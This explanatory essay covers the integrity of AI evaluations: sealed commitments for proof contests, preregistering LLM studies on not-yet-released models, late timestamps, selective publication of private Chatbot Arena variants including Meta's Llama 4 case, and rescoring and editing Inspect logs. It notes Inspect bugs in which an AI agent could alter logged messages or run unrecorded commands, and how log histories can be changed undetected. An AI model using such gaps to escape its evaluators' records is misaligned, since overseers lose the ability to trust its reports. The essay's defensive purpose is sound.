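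Contests that require proofs are harder to cheat in, because guessing the right answer isn't enough. But an entrant whose proof has a gap could commit to 20 versions that each fill the gap differently, read the official solution, and then reveal the version that works. If each version had an independent 10 percent chance of being right, at least one would be right about 88 percent of the time.

The remedy is again to set a fixed date for opening all commitments and to count any left unopened as failures. Readers would then see one correct proof among 20 attempts. The contest also needs to decide in advance which version counts, for example the last one before the deadline. To apply such a rule, readers would need to know which problem each digest belongs to, which the Ramanujan list does not show.

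The rule also fails if one person can enter under several names and abandon most of them. The Ramanujan list includes an entrant called "11" and several who gave only initials. Organizers could verify each entrant's identity, keep the name private, and publish a fixed pseudonym for each person.

Organizers can avoid the problem more simply by collecting the files along with the digests. The Ramanujan group encouraged entrants to email their submissions as well as using the web page. If it received every file before releasing its own proofs, entrants could not choose among their versions afterwards.

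### What happened to the submissions

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports 228 submissions, 65 more than the number of entries on the public list, so the list is not a one-to-one record of what the group assessed. Some people may have submitted only by email or put solutions to several problems in one file.

The group set aside 39 submissions because the same people had later sent newer versions of them. That left 137 submissions on the eight formulas the group had already proved. Human reviewers judged 54 of the written proofs correct (39 percent), 30 partly correct and 53 seriously flawed. One of the two open conjectures, a formula from knot theory, received a complete proof in Lean, while the other remains open.

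Counting only the newest versions is reasonable, but it affects the success rate. Thirty of the older versions concerned the eight proved formulas. If all thirty were wrong, 54 of 167 attempts were correct proofs, or 32 percent. The submission guidelines do not cover how the group would treat repeat submissions. Setting this rule before the challenge opened would have removed any doubt about whether the results influenced it.

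The challenge also could not measure what AI can do alone. Entrants reported their own tools, and about 39 percent of submissions named no AI system, although the group believes their authors used one. A single person judged each part of a submission, whereas First Proof used at least two referees. The judges also had much more to review, with 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. Sorani and colleagues tested whether AI judges could help, but three models matched the human verdict on only 66 percent of the written proofs. Giving them summaries and basic checks of the submitted code did not improve this figure.

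The group released its verdicts without names and shuffled them within each problem so that nobody could match them to the public list. This spares private individuals the embarrassment of failing publicly, which was less of a concern for First Proof, whose entrants were companies and academic teams. But it also prevents outsiders from learning whether the group counted the late entry, or which digests belong to versions it set aside. The group could mark each of the 163 digests as "assessed", "replaced by a newer version" or "too late" without revealing anyone's grade.

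## Preregistering a study for a language model not yet released

Sealed answers keep a model from copying a solution, but they do not stop researchers from running an experiment in private and registering the plan afterwards. A public language model answers in seconds, so a researcher can get a result and register the study on the same day. In June 2026, three researchers proposed a form of preregistration that prevents most people from doing this by requiring the study to run on a model that has not been released yet.

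### How easily researchers can find a result first

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example by political ideology. They have to choose a model, word the prompt (the model's instructions) and set options such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much these choices matter. They redid 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 models and a handful of prompts, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. Other combinations reversed the direction of 68.3 percent of the true effects. Honest researchers are also at risk, since even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent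 of the hypotheses.

Experiments that use models in place of human subjects have the same problem. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template that asks for the exact model version, the full text of every prompt and the number of prompts the researchers tried beforehand. Researchers must also confirm that they have not started collecting data, though Vaccaro acknowledges that they could be lying. Because the models already exist, a dishonest researcher could run the whole study before preregistering it. Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, called this PARKing, for "pre-registering after the results are known",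 and concluded that journals had no way to detect it. Shared data files do not help much, because anyone can backdate a file by changing the computer's clock.

Some economists have concluded that preregistration is pointless here. Vaccaro quotes John Horton and colleagues, who wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can search through so many versions. Both have a point, because cheap experiments give readers more reason to want a commitment but also mean that an ordinary preregistration proves less.

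### A rule that picks the model

Under the June 2026 protocol, researchers first develop their procedure on current models, with as many trial runs as they like. They then register the final procedure, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. They do the official run on the first eligible model released after registration. The researchers could not have tuned their prompts to get a certain result from this model, even if they did so with older ones.

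The rule for selecting the model must leave the researchers no choice. In their own test of the protocol, the team accepted general-purpose conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were available on OpenRouter, a single interface to many companies' models. They excluded small models, such as those labeled "mini" or "lite", and specialized ones, such as coding models. If two eligible models came out at once, the team would use the one OpenRouter listed first. They would also exclude any model that gave unusable answers more than half the time. Without a fixed limit, a researcher could dismiss an inconvenient model as broken.

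A reader can confirm that a plan was registered before the model's public release by comparing the plan's trusted timestamp with the release date. This check fails for people who had earlier access to the model, especially the developer's own staff. A company that preregisters a test of its own next model therefore gains little credibility from the protocol, because it may have been running that model for months.

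### Twenty models and two tasks

The team tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model had to classify each of 100 reviews of machine learning papers as written by a person or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before the public had access to today's chatbots, so the true share of AI-written reviews was 0 percent. In the second, the model had to identify which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of consecutive days from people's food diaries. The second day was lower in 50 percent of the pairs.

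A manipulation counted as successful if the model labeled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53 percent of the pairs. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings: six different prompts, two variants of the plainest prompt with less and more randomness, and three versions that gave the model ten items at a time. One prompt hinted at the desired answer by presenting the second day as a follow-up on which healthier substitutions might have reduced the calories.

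The 20 models came out between August 2025 and May 2026. The team registered its own study after the first 14 had been released and before the other six. For the 14 older models, the team worked out what would have happened if someone had registered a successful manipulation at the time and then had to run it on the next model.

The mitigation rate is the share of successful manipulations that fail on the next model:

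mitigation rate = manipulations that fail on the next model / all successful manipulations that can be checked on it

If the next model gave no usable answers with a configuration, the team used the one after it.

GPT 5.4 was the last model before the team registered its study, and Grok 4.20 was the first eligible one afterwards. On the food diaries, six configurations had reached 53 percent with GPT 5.4:

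| Configuration | GPT 5.4 | Grok 4.20 | Still at least 53%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 56% | 48% | No |
| Plain prompt, less randomness | 55% | 50% | No |
| Plain prompt, more randomness | 54% | 58% | Yes |
| Ten pairs at a time | 55% | 50% | No |
| Ten at a time, less randomness | 53% | 52% | No |
| Ten at a time, more randomness | 55% | 46% | No |

Five of the six manipulations failed, a mitigation rate of 83 percent. On the reviews, only one configuration had worked with GPT 5.4, and its result fell from 4 to 2 percent. In total, six of the seven manipulations (86 percent) failed in the preregistered test. With only seven cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly 100 percent.

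The full series of models gives a firmer estimate. On the reviews, 17 of the 23 manipulations that succeeded on one model failed on the next (73.9 percent; 95 percent confidence interval, 54 to 88). On the food diaries, 32 of 44 failed (72.7 percent; interval, 58 to 84).

### The quarter that carried over

About a quarter of the manipulations still worked on the next model, for different reasons in the two tasks.

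On the reviews, some configurations exposed a weakness that several models shared. Of the six manipulations that worked again on another model, four gave the model ten reviews at a time. These four worked on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then on Claude Opus 4.6, and then on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labeled 11 to 13 of the 100 human reviews as AI-written. Across all models and configurations, 23 of 197 valid results (12 percent) reached the threshold. A manipulation that had just worked had a 26 percent chance of working again, about twice the overall rate.

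The food diaries show hardly any such effect. Of the 184 valid results, 44 (24 percent) reached the threshold, and 12 of those 44 (27 percent) carried over. A configuration that had just worked was barely more likely than any other to work on the next model. Even if the tuning had no lasting effect, the mitigation rate would have been only about 76 percent, because some results reach the threshold by luck.

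The threshold for the food diaries was also low. Someone tossing a coin 100 times would get at least 53 heads about 31 percent of the time. The usual standard in science, a 5 percent chance of a false positive, would have required 59. Only two of the 184 results were that high, and both came from a model with fewer than 100 usable answers. When the team tried other thresholds, the mitigation rate stayed high unless the threshold was very small. But the experiment provides little evidence about manipulations strong enough to pass a conventional significance test, and the team leaves a version using such tests to future work.

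A positive result under this protocol can still be false, but on the food diaries, preregistering a study for the next model removed nearly all the advantage gained by searching for a good configuration.

### Ways to cheat the protocol

A calculating researcher would choose carefully which successful manipulation to register. The team tried registering the configuration with the highest result on the latest model, and also the one that had worked on the most models so far. The mitigation rate was at least 60 percent with either strategy. A researcher could also make only one company's models eligible, hoping that they resemble one another. The rate was then at least 50 percent for each of the four companies, but some of these figures are based on very few cases.

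A protocol that always reported "no effect" would have a perfect mitigation rate, so the team also checked whether the protocol still detected real effects. They resampled the food diaries so that the second day was lower in 55 to 95 percent of the pairs. The next model detected these effects about as often as a second run on the same model did.

Waiting for a new model does not help prevent selective reporting if the researcher hasn't committed to a procedure. Four of the six models released after the team registered its study had at least one configuration that reached a threshold, and a researcher free to search configurations could have found and reported it.

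Researchers could also register several plans and report only the one that works, which Yamada calls overissuing. If each manipulation independently has a 27 percent chance of carrying over, five plans give an 80 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Some registries make this harder. According to the research methods blog Data Colada, the platform AsPredicted flags preregistrations that are too similar and links those for similar studies registered within days of each other. A researcher who spread the plans over several platforms might still go undetected.

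### The cost of not choosing the model

Someone who registered on a random day during the period studied would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next eligible model, with a median of about 10 days.

Giving up the choice of model is a greater drawback. The next release may be expensive or unsuited to the task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for example, gave no usable results with any configuration in either task. A single release may also be unusual, so the team ran the study on five later models as well. The protocol is also unsuitable for questions about a particular product. A hospital considering the drug-interaction model needs results for that model rather than for the next release.

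For questions about language models in general, having to use a new model may be an advantage. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of academic papers that evaluated language models. The median paper tested models that trailed the best one available at the time by more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet trails Claude Opus 4.5. Only 18.4 percent of the full-text papers stated when the tests were run. The first eligible release is not always the most capable model, but it is recent, and the plan and the release together show the earliest date the official run could have started.

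Researchers who need a particular existing model can leave something else undecided until after they register. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, asked whether two OpenAI models would turn a theory into more similar programs if it came as explicit instructions instead of ordinary prose. Panossian sealed the plan with both a time-stamping authority and OpenTimestamps on August 4, then used a later output of NIST's randomness beacon, a public source of random numbers, to assign formats to the texts. Nobody could have known those numbers when the plan was sealed. But both models were already public, so the method does not rule out private rehearsals with other random numbers. Neither of the study's two predictions held up, so Panossian probably had not rehearsed until they did.

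### Timestamps that came 5 to 22 minutes late

Most preregistered AI studies still use existing models and data, so readers need to know that the plan was written before the results were obtained. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, discloses that the timestamps do not establish this order for part of the study.

Gracia searched public training datasets for mistakes that official bodies had corrected, such as errors in EU laws. In one legal dataset, 1,989 of 2,082 testable errors (95.5 percent) remained uncorrected. Before each step, Gracia wrote down the question, the data, the measures and a prediction of the result, hashed the files and timestamped the digest with OpenTimestamps.

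For four steps, including the search of the legal dataset, the digest was in a Bitcoin block before the first results. For three others, the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results. Those three steps were judging how serious the errors were, counting copies of the errors on the web, and testing whether a model trained on legal texts preferred the uncorrected versions.

The delay is plausibly innocent. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a draft technical standard, notes that services that combine many digests typically take hours to get them into a block. Gracia could easily have submitted the plans before starting and seen results before the blocks appeared. Bitcoin block times are also too imprecise for a gap of 5 to 22 minutes to prove which came first.

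An outsider can therefore conclude that these three plans have not changed since shortly after the first results. To check whether Gracia wrote them before seeing any results, an outsider has to rely on Gracia's own logs. Gracia could have provided better evidence by waiting for the block before starting, or by getting a second timestamp from an authority that replies immediately.

The late timestamps matter more for some steps than for others. Gracia had predicted that the legal model would prefer the uncorrected text at least 5 percentage points more often than its base model did, but it preferred that text 1.6 points less often. Someone inventing a plan afterwards would be unlikely to include a failed prediction. The count of serious errors is more sensitive to hindsight. Gracia reports that 46 of 100 randomly chosen errors were serious, but only 20 without errors about the scope of a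 law, which Gracia calls the most debatable class. Someone who chose the classes after seeing the errors could have more than doubled the count.

The timestamp was on time, but it did not fully protect the main result. Gracia's search rule for the legal dataset failed its first check, getting 24 of 30 cases right. Gracia then changed the rule without sealing the new version, which got 30 of 30 right on a new sample. The 95.5 percent result depends on the changed rule. Readers can rerun the search and judge the rule without relying on the dates, because Gracia published the scripts and used fixed versions of public datasets.

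Other studies offer weaker evidence of their timing because they rely on local timestamps, which help only readers who already trust the researchers. *norregel* (2026) tested models' knowledge of figures in Norwegian law. Its author saved the plan and the list of models locally ten seconds before the first log began, but published the list only after finishing the runs and the analysis. The study discloses this and two later changes to the list, one of which followed a discarded run. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), logs show the first plan nine minutes before the first session that used its test material.

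### Sixty societies and a broken embargo

A reliably dated plan can still fail to control what researchers see during the study. For *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) planned to keep all final test results unseen until the last of 60 AI systems had finished training, but the software evaluated each system as soon as it was ready.

In Marincat, a "society" is four successive calls to one small language model. The calls pass learned messages down a chain to solve an arithmetic problem. In some societies each call could read only its own part of the problem, while in others it could read the whole problem. Marincat predicted that the restricted societies would do better on new combinations of operations. The prediction would be confirmed only if at least 11 of 12 matched pairs differed by 20 percentage points or more on both two-step and three-step problems.

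Marincat published the code and decision rules, with a digest of each of 38 files. The independent archive Software Heritage stored a copy on September 11, 2026, before Marincat generated the problems. All 12 pairs then met the requirement. The restricted societies had a median accuracy of 100 percent, compared with at most about 15 percent for those that could read everything.

But 59 of the 60 evaluations ran before the last society had finished training, and Marincat discloses that summaries of the results had been inspected before the official verdict. Such an embargo is useful because someone who sees early results could stop at a favorable moment or find a reason to retrain societies that did badly. Marincat reports no such changes and writes that reruns followed only logged technical failures.

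The early results also complicated a correction. The program that compiled the results stopped with an error because it expected 1,224 single-operation test cases and found 2,448 (12 operations × 3 positions × 17 starting values × 4 phrasings). The expected number came from an older version with only two phrasings. Marincat published the corrected number and started the verdict program 33 seconds later.

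A researcher who changes a number after seeing results and just before the verdict normally deserves suspicion, but an outsider can check this multiplication against the archived specification, which already required four phrasings. The number was only a consistency check and was not used in any score. Marincat also kept the original file and a record of the failed attempt, so readers can confirm that nothing else changed.

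An outsider can also apply the archived decision rules to the published results and retest the 60 final models. The smallest differences were 71 points on two-step problems and 39 on three-step ones, so the result does not depend on a narrow margin. Marincat reports an earlier study as a formal failure because its score of 0.6988 fell just short of the 0.70 threshold.

None of this can show that the early results had no influence on how Marincat ran the rest of the study. Marincat did not keep some evidence that might have helped, including the full records of the checks that each rented computer had to pass before training. Some later tests of how the societies communicate ran more than once by mistake. Marincat used the first copy of the results collected and did not keep all the others, so nobody can check whether they agreed. The software could have enforced the embargo by refusing to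 evaluate any society until all 60 final models existed.

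## Chatbot Arena: private test runs and selective publication

Developers could deliberately run many tests on Chatbot Arena, an influential public ranking of AI models, see the scores in private and publish only the best. Marincat also ran some tests more than once and did not keep every result, but it repeated them by mistake.

Researchers at Berkeley and other universities launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena, which sells evaluations to AI developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026.

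### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote and does not count votes cast after the names are revealed.

Ranking models by how often they win would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model a score and predicts each battle from the gap between two scores. On the scale familiar from chess ratings, the prediction is

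P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model 100 points ahead wins 64 percent of the time. A program finds the scores that best fit all the votes. Each score is an estimate whose margin of error shrinks as votes accumulate.

Developers can also enter unreleased models under codenames. Arena collects votes on them and tells the developer the result, but adds a score to the public ranking only if the developer releases the model.

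### Twenty-seven codenames from Meta

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied the site using records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena removes private tests from its data before sharing it, so the team also used a program to ask the models in 5,864 battles on the site who they were, between January and March 2025. This hardly affected the ranking, because Arena discards votes on answers that reveal a model's identity.

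On the main leaderboard, the responses of 27 codenamed models identified them as Meta's shortly before Meta released Llama 4 in April. The responses of ten others identified them as Google's. The team found 16 more codenamed models from Meta on the image leaderboard, and no codenamed models from academic labs on either leaderboard.

A model's answers about its origin are imperfect evidence, because a model that another company had built on Llama might also answer that Meta trained it. For two of the 27, the identification rests on a single answer each. Llama 4 also came in several sizes, so these were not necessarily 27 attempts at the same place in the ranking. But Arena's operators did not dispute the count in their detailed reply. Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows the 27 scores.

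To find out how much repeated testing could help, the team submitted two identical copies of one model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which develops competing models.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. They also want Arena to list every model it retires, retire equal shares of open and proprietary models, and choose battles to reduce uncertainty instead of favoring the big developers.

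### The best of 27 equal models

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that all have a true score of 1,300. Each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, so about two thirds of them fall within 5 points of 1,300. Any one variant has a 2 percent chance of scoring 1,310 or more, but there is a 46 percent chance that at least one of the 27 will. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 10 points, or 2.0 standard errors, too high.

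| Equally good variants | Average error of the best score, standard error of 5 | Average error of the best score, standard error of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| 27 | 10.0 | 22.0 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 24.7 |

A standard error of 11 is roughly what the margins of error in the experiment with identical copies imply.

Ten points is a small difference in quality, since a model 10 points ahead of another wins only 51.4 percent of battles against it. It can still be worth several places in the ranking, and it can reverse the order of two developers. If a competitor's only model has a true score of 1,305, the developer with 27 variants is weaker but will usually rank higher.

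### The operators' reply

The operators answered in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed several claims.

| Criticism | Operators' reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated policy favors a few developers | The policy has been public since March 2024, and anyone may test as many variants as capacity allows. Cohere tested nine models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI | The operators promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the old wording was unclear |
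| Private testing can add 100 points | The 100 points came from an arbitrary assumption. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades | The paper now gives about 50 points for 20 variants, though one summary still gives 100 for ten |
| Identical models get different scores | The margins of error overlap | True, but a developer who publishes the higher score profits from that error |
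| Open models get little of the data | The paper left out models such as Llama, and the true share is 40.9% | The paper counts two kinds of open models separately. Together they have 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree |
| Training on Arena data can improve results by 112% | The test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, not Arena's voters | True, so the evidence is indirect, though Singh and colleagues say the test's rankings closely track Arena's |
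| Developers can withhold bad scores | Arena has always published results only for publicly available models | This confirms the practice |

The operators' figure of 11 points matches the table of averages above, which gives 11.2 for 50 variants and a standard error of 5. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they explain that the error from selecting the highest score grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks as votes come in. This error halves when the number of votes quadruples.

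Much of the disagreement about the size of the gain arises because the operators count only luck, while Singh and colleagues also include real differences between variants in their simulation. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the standard error is again 5. The top scorer's measured score will then be about 31.6 points above the average variant's, with 28.4 points from real differences and 3.2 from luck. The operators argue that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, which is a fair defense of the real part of the gain.

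However, a model that wins more votes is not necessarily better at other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. The win rate against a fixed opponent on the 500 questions rose from 23.5 percent with no Arena data to 49.9 percent with the most, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent.

### When private tests are harmless

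Private testing does not inflate the published score if Arena scores the chosen variant only on fresh votes. Suppose the winner of the 27 variants scored 1,310 on 3,000 private votes although its true score is 1,300. New votes will on average put it at 1,300, so the error disappears if Arena discards the private votes. If Arena pools old and new votes, an average error of 5 points remains after 3,000 new votes, and it takes 27,000 to reduce the error to one point.

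A developer can also use its own tests to choose among its variants and submit only the winner to Arena. This does not bias the score either, because the choice does not depend on Arena's votes.

Fresh votes still leave developers with some advantages. The score gets the most attention on launch day, before those votes arrive. Developers also receive users' conversations with their unreleased models, so they can collect more conversations by testing more variants. Singh and colleagues raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9 percent with one variant to 19.4 percent with three. These prompts are useful for training because some recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January.

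### The Llama 4 version in second place

Fresh votes also do not help customers if the ranked model is not the one they get, an issue raised in a separate dispute over Llama 4. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the main statements on both sides. Meta's launch announcement credited an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model with a score of 1,417. That version ranked second, but the model people could download was different.

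On April 8 the operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of its battles and promised to change their rules. The Decoder (2025), a news site, noted that the experimental version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The standard version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

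Meta defended itself by saying that it experiments with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labeled this one "Experimental". A careful reader could have noticed the difference from the label, but not how much it mattered. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported.

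If Meta had published a digest of the ranked model's weights, it could have exposed this switch, because the downloadable Maverick would not have matched the digest. Someone would also have had to confirm that the digest belonged to the model answering Arena's users.

### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* gives the rules as of late October 2026. Developers may still test several variants of an unreleased model, "subject to our system's constraints". Each variant gets its own codename and collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws it first. Arena then shares the result privately and removes the variant from the site. The rules set no fixed limit on the number of variants and do not require anyone to publish the scores of rejected variants.

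If the developer releases a model that it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes". In 2025, the operators promised to keep such a label on a model until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers every model tested under a codename, but it no longer specifies the number of votes or whether the private votes still count after the label is removed.

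Arena is stricter about models that are already public. Once it starts testing one, the developer cannot stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. This is essentially the ban on retractions that Singh and colleagues wanted, except that it doesn't cover private variants. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models.

The rules on switching models are stricter too. A developer that first releases a model on Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release elsewhere, and must make the model generally available within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can be retested. The April version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allowed developers of public models to choose a system prompt, a standing instruction that can change a model's style considerably. This option does not appear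 in the October version.

### A register of every attempt

A digest of the published score would not have exposed the private tests. If Meta had hashed and timestamped the score of 1,417 when Arena calculated it, the digest would still match, because nobody changed the score. Readers did not know the other variants' scores, just as readers of OpenAI's mathematics results did not know how many attempts its staff had chosen from.

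Arena could provide this information in a public register modeled on those for clinical trials. It would open an entry before the first vote on each variant, and keep the entry visible if the developer withdrew. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests three variants:

| Opened | Codename | Planned votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | heron | 3,000 | 1,296, not released |
| March 3 | otter | 3,000 | Withdrawn after 900 votes, at 1,281 |
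| March 10 | lynx | 3,000 | 1,310; released April 5; 1,301 on fresh votes |

Readers would see that the score of 1,310 was the best of three attempts, and that most of its lead over heron disappeared on new votes. The planned number of votes matters because without it a developer could stop a test while the score happened to be high.

Developers have a legitimate reason to keep unreleased products secret, so each entry could contain a commitment to the developer's name, made with a nonce. Arena would open the commitment when the product launched or after a year, whichever came first. With this deadline, Arena would also reveal developers whose variants all failed.

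In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues instead conclude from the Arena case that benchmarks should keep their scoring and reporting rules private along with their questions, so that developers cannot exploit them. Keeping the reporting rules private would make selective publication harder to detect, because readers can notice a missing result only if they know which results the organizers are supposed to publish.

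Medical registries depend on researchers to register their trials, but a developer cannot test a model on Arena without Arena's knowledge. The register's weak point would be Arena, which earns its income from the developers it ranks. Arena could publish a digest of the whole register every day so that it could not delete an entry later without detection.

Outsiders could look for tests that Arena never registered by repeating the crawl and checking every codename against the register. At Singh and colleagues' rate of about 150 battles a day, a ten-day crawl would almost certainly find a model that took part in 1 percent of battles, but would have about a one-in-five chance of missing a model that took part in 0.1 percent.

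## Inspect logs and revised answer keys: rescoring stored runs

Arena cannot ask last year's visitors to vote again, but evaluators who mark answers with an answer key or a grading program can correct the key or program and apply it to the stored answers without running the model again. This process, called rescoring, is the normal way to repair a scoring mistake, but it is also an easy way to look for a better score.

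Inspect is free evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its commands for rescoring, editing and excluding results change how a model's answers are scored or counted, but not the answers themselves. They don't stop anyone from changing the answers by other means.

### What a log holds

Inspect writes a log file for each task it evaluates. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* describes the contents, which include observations and interpretations.

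| Part of the log | Contents | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation details | Task, model, time of creation | Observation |
| Plan | Procedure and model settings | Observation |
| Samples | For each question, the input, the model's output and a transcript of events | Observation |
| Samples | The correct answer and the score | Interpretation |
| Results | Averages and other totals | Interpretation |
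| Statistics and errors | Tokens used, error messages | Observation |
| Updates | Later changes to the log's labels, with author and reason | Interpretation |

By default, Inspect saves the raw data it exchanges with the model's provider only for the first few calls and any that fail. It also saves the provider's ID for each response, so an auditor could ask the provider to confirm that a particular exchange happened.

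The observations in a log can be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* lists fixes for two such bugs in October 2026. Logged inputs and outputs could change if an AI agent later edited a message, and an agent's commands could run without being recorded in the transcript. A digest would not reveal either error, so evaluators should report which version of Inspect they used to let readers look up its bugs.

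### Marking the same answers again

Evaluators can switch off scoring during a run and score the log later with `inspect score`. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* recommends this to people still developing a grader, since they don't have to rerun the model each time. Scoring later also lets evaluators hash and timestamp the answers before anybody knows the score.

By default, the command leaves the original log unchanged and writes a second file with "-scored" in its name. If the log already has scores, the command keeps them and adds the new ones. Evaluators can use one option to overwrite the original file and another to replace the existing scores. An evaluator who uses both and has no other copy of the log loses the original scores.

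The new grader can be completely different from the old one. The documentation includes a short program that scores one log with four language models as graders.

Rescoring someone else's log with the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect score* command is risky because the command runs code named in the log. It comes with a warning to use it only on trusted logs, which is a problem for outsiders who want to check a company's score because they distrust the company. They can reduce the risk by supplying their own grader, so that Inspect does not load the company's task file to rebuild the totals, and by working on an isolated computer.

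### Editing and excluding single results

Evaluators can correct a single score with the `edit_score()` function by entering the new value, their name and a reason. Inspect keeps the original value and all later ones in the score's history, adds the edit to the transcript of events, and recalculates the totals.

Two newer commands deal with attempts that went wrong, for example because a server crashed. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect log*, `exclude` removes a question from the totals but keeps its transcript, any error message and the earlier score. The `zero` command scores the attempt as if the model had done nothing. Before using it, evaluators run the question again with a program that makes no attempt, and Inspect then copies that program's score. This is usually zero, but doing nothing sometimes earns points, for example if the correct response is to leave a file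 unchanged.

The choice between these commands can change a score substantially. Suppose a model answers 170 of 200 questions correctly, and 10 of its 30 failures are crashes. It scores 89.5 percent (170 of 190) if the evaluators exclude the crashes, and 85 percent if they score them as zero. Excluding a crash is fairer if the evaluators' server failed, and scoring it as zero is fairer if the model caused it. The evaluators should write down their rule for handling crashes before the run.

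### A grader bug in 12 of 200 answers

Suppose the evaluators run the drug-interaction model once on its 200 questions, with a pass mark of 85 percent. Their grader treats any answer containing "avoid" as a warning. The model gets 164 marks, or 82 percent, and fails.

An evaluator then notices that the grader has misread the sentence "There is no need to avoid this combination". The team corrects the grader and runs it on all 200 stored answers, which changes twelve marks. In nine cases the drugs were safe together, and the grader had marked a correct answer wrong. In the other three the drugs were dangerous together, and the grader had credited the model with a warning it hadn't given.

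The evaluators make the 12 edits in a copy of the log. The records might look like this:

| Question | Old mark | New mark | Author | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 1 | R. Okafor | Grader read "no need to avoid" as a warning; drugs are safe together |
| 58 | 1 | 0 | R. Okafor | Grader read "no need to avoid" as a warning; drugs are dangerous together |
| Ten more | | | R. Okafor | Same bug |

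The new score is 164 + 9 − 3 = 170, or exactly 85 percent. Other ways of handling the same bug would have given different results:

| Treatment of the 12 answers | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original marks | 164 of 200 | 82.0% |
| Correct all 12 | 170 of 200 | 85.0% |
| Correct only the nine unfair failures | 173 of 200 | 86.5% |
| Exclude all 12 | 161 of 188 | 85.6% |

Excluding all 12 answers raises the score above the correct figure because it discards three real failures along with nine real successes. Evaluators have no reason to exclude an answer they can mark properly.

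The report should give both scores and explain how the first became the second:

> The registered grader gave a score of 82.0 percent (164 of 200), below the pass mark of 85 percent. On March 12 the evaluators found that it had misclassified "no need to avoid" as a warning. They ran a corrected grader on all 200 stored answers without rerunning the model. Nine answers changed from incorrect to correct and three from correct to incorrect, raising the score to 85.0 percent (170 of 200). Both logs, both graders and their digests are available.

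The corrected score is still open to doubt because the evaluators already knew the model had failed when they found the bug, and they might not have looked as hard if it had passed. With 200 questions, the score also has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a result exactly at the pass mark is weak evidence that the model is good enough. A second test with new questions and the corrected grader would address both problems.

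### The history is part of the file

Inspect stores the edit history in the same file as the scores. Anyone who can change the file can therefore change the history too.

Both `exclude` and `zero` rewrite the log in place. An edit made with `edit_score()` exists only in memory until someone saves it, and the function that saves logs writes to the original location unless the user names another. That function also saves changes people make directly, without `edit_score()`, so a dishonest evaluator could replace a wrong answer with a right one and Inspect would add nothing to the history. The author's name proves little, because users can type any name.

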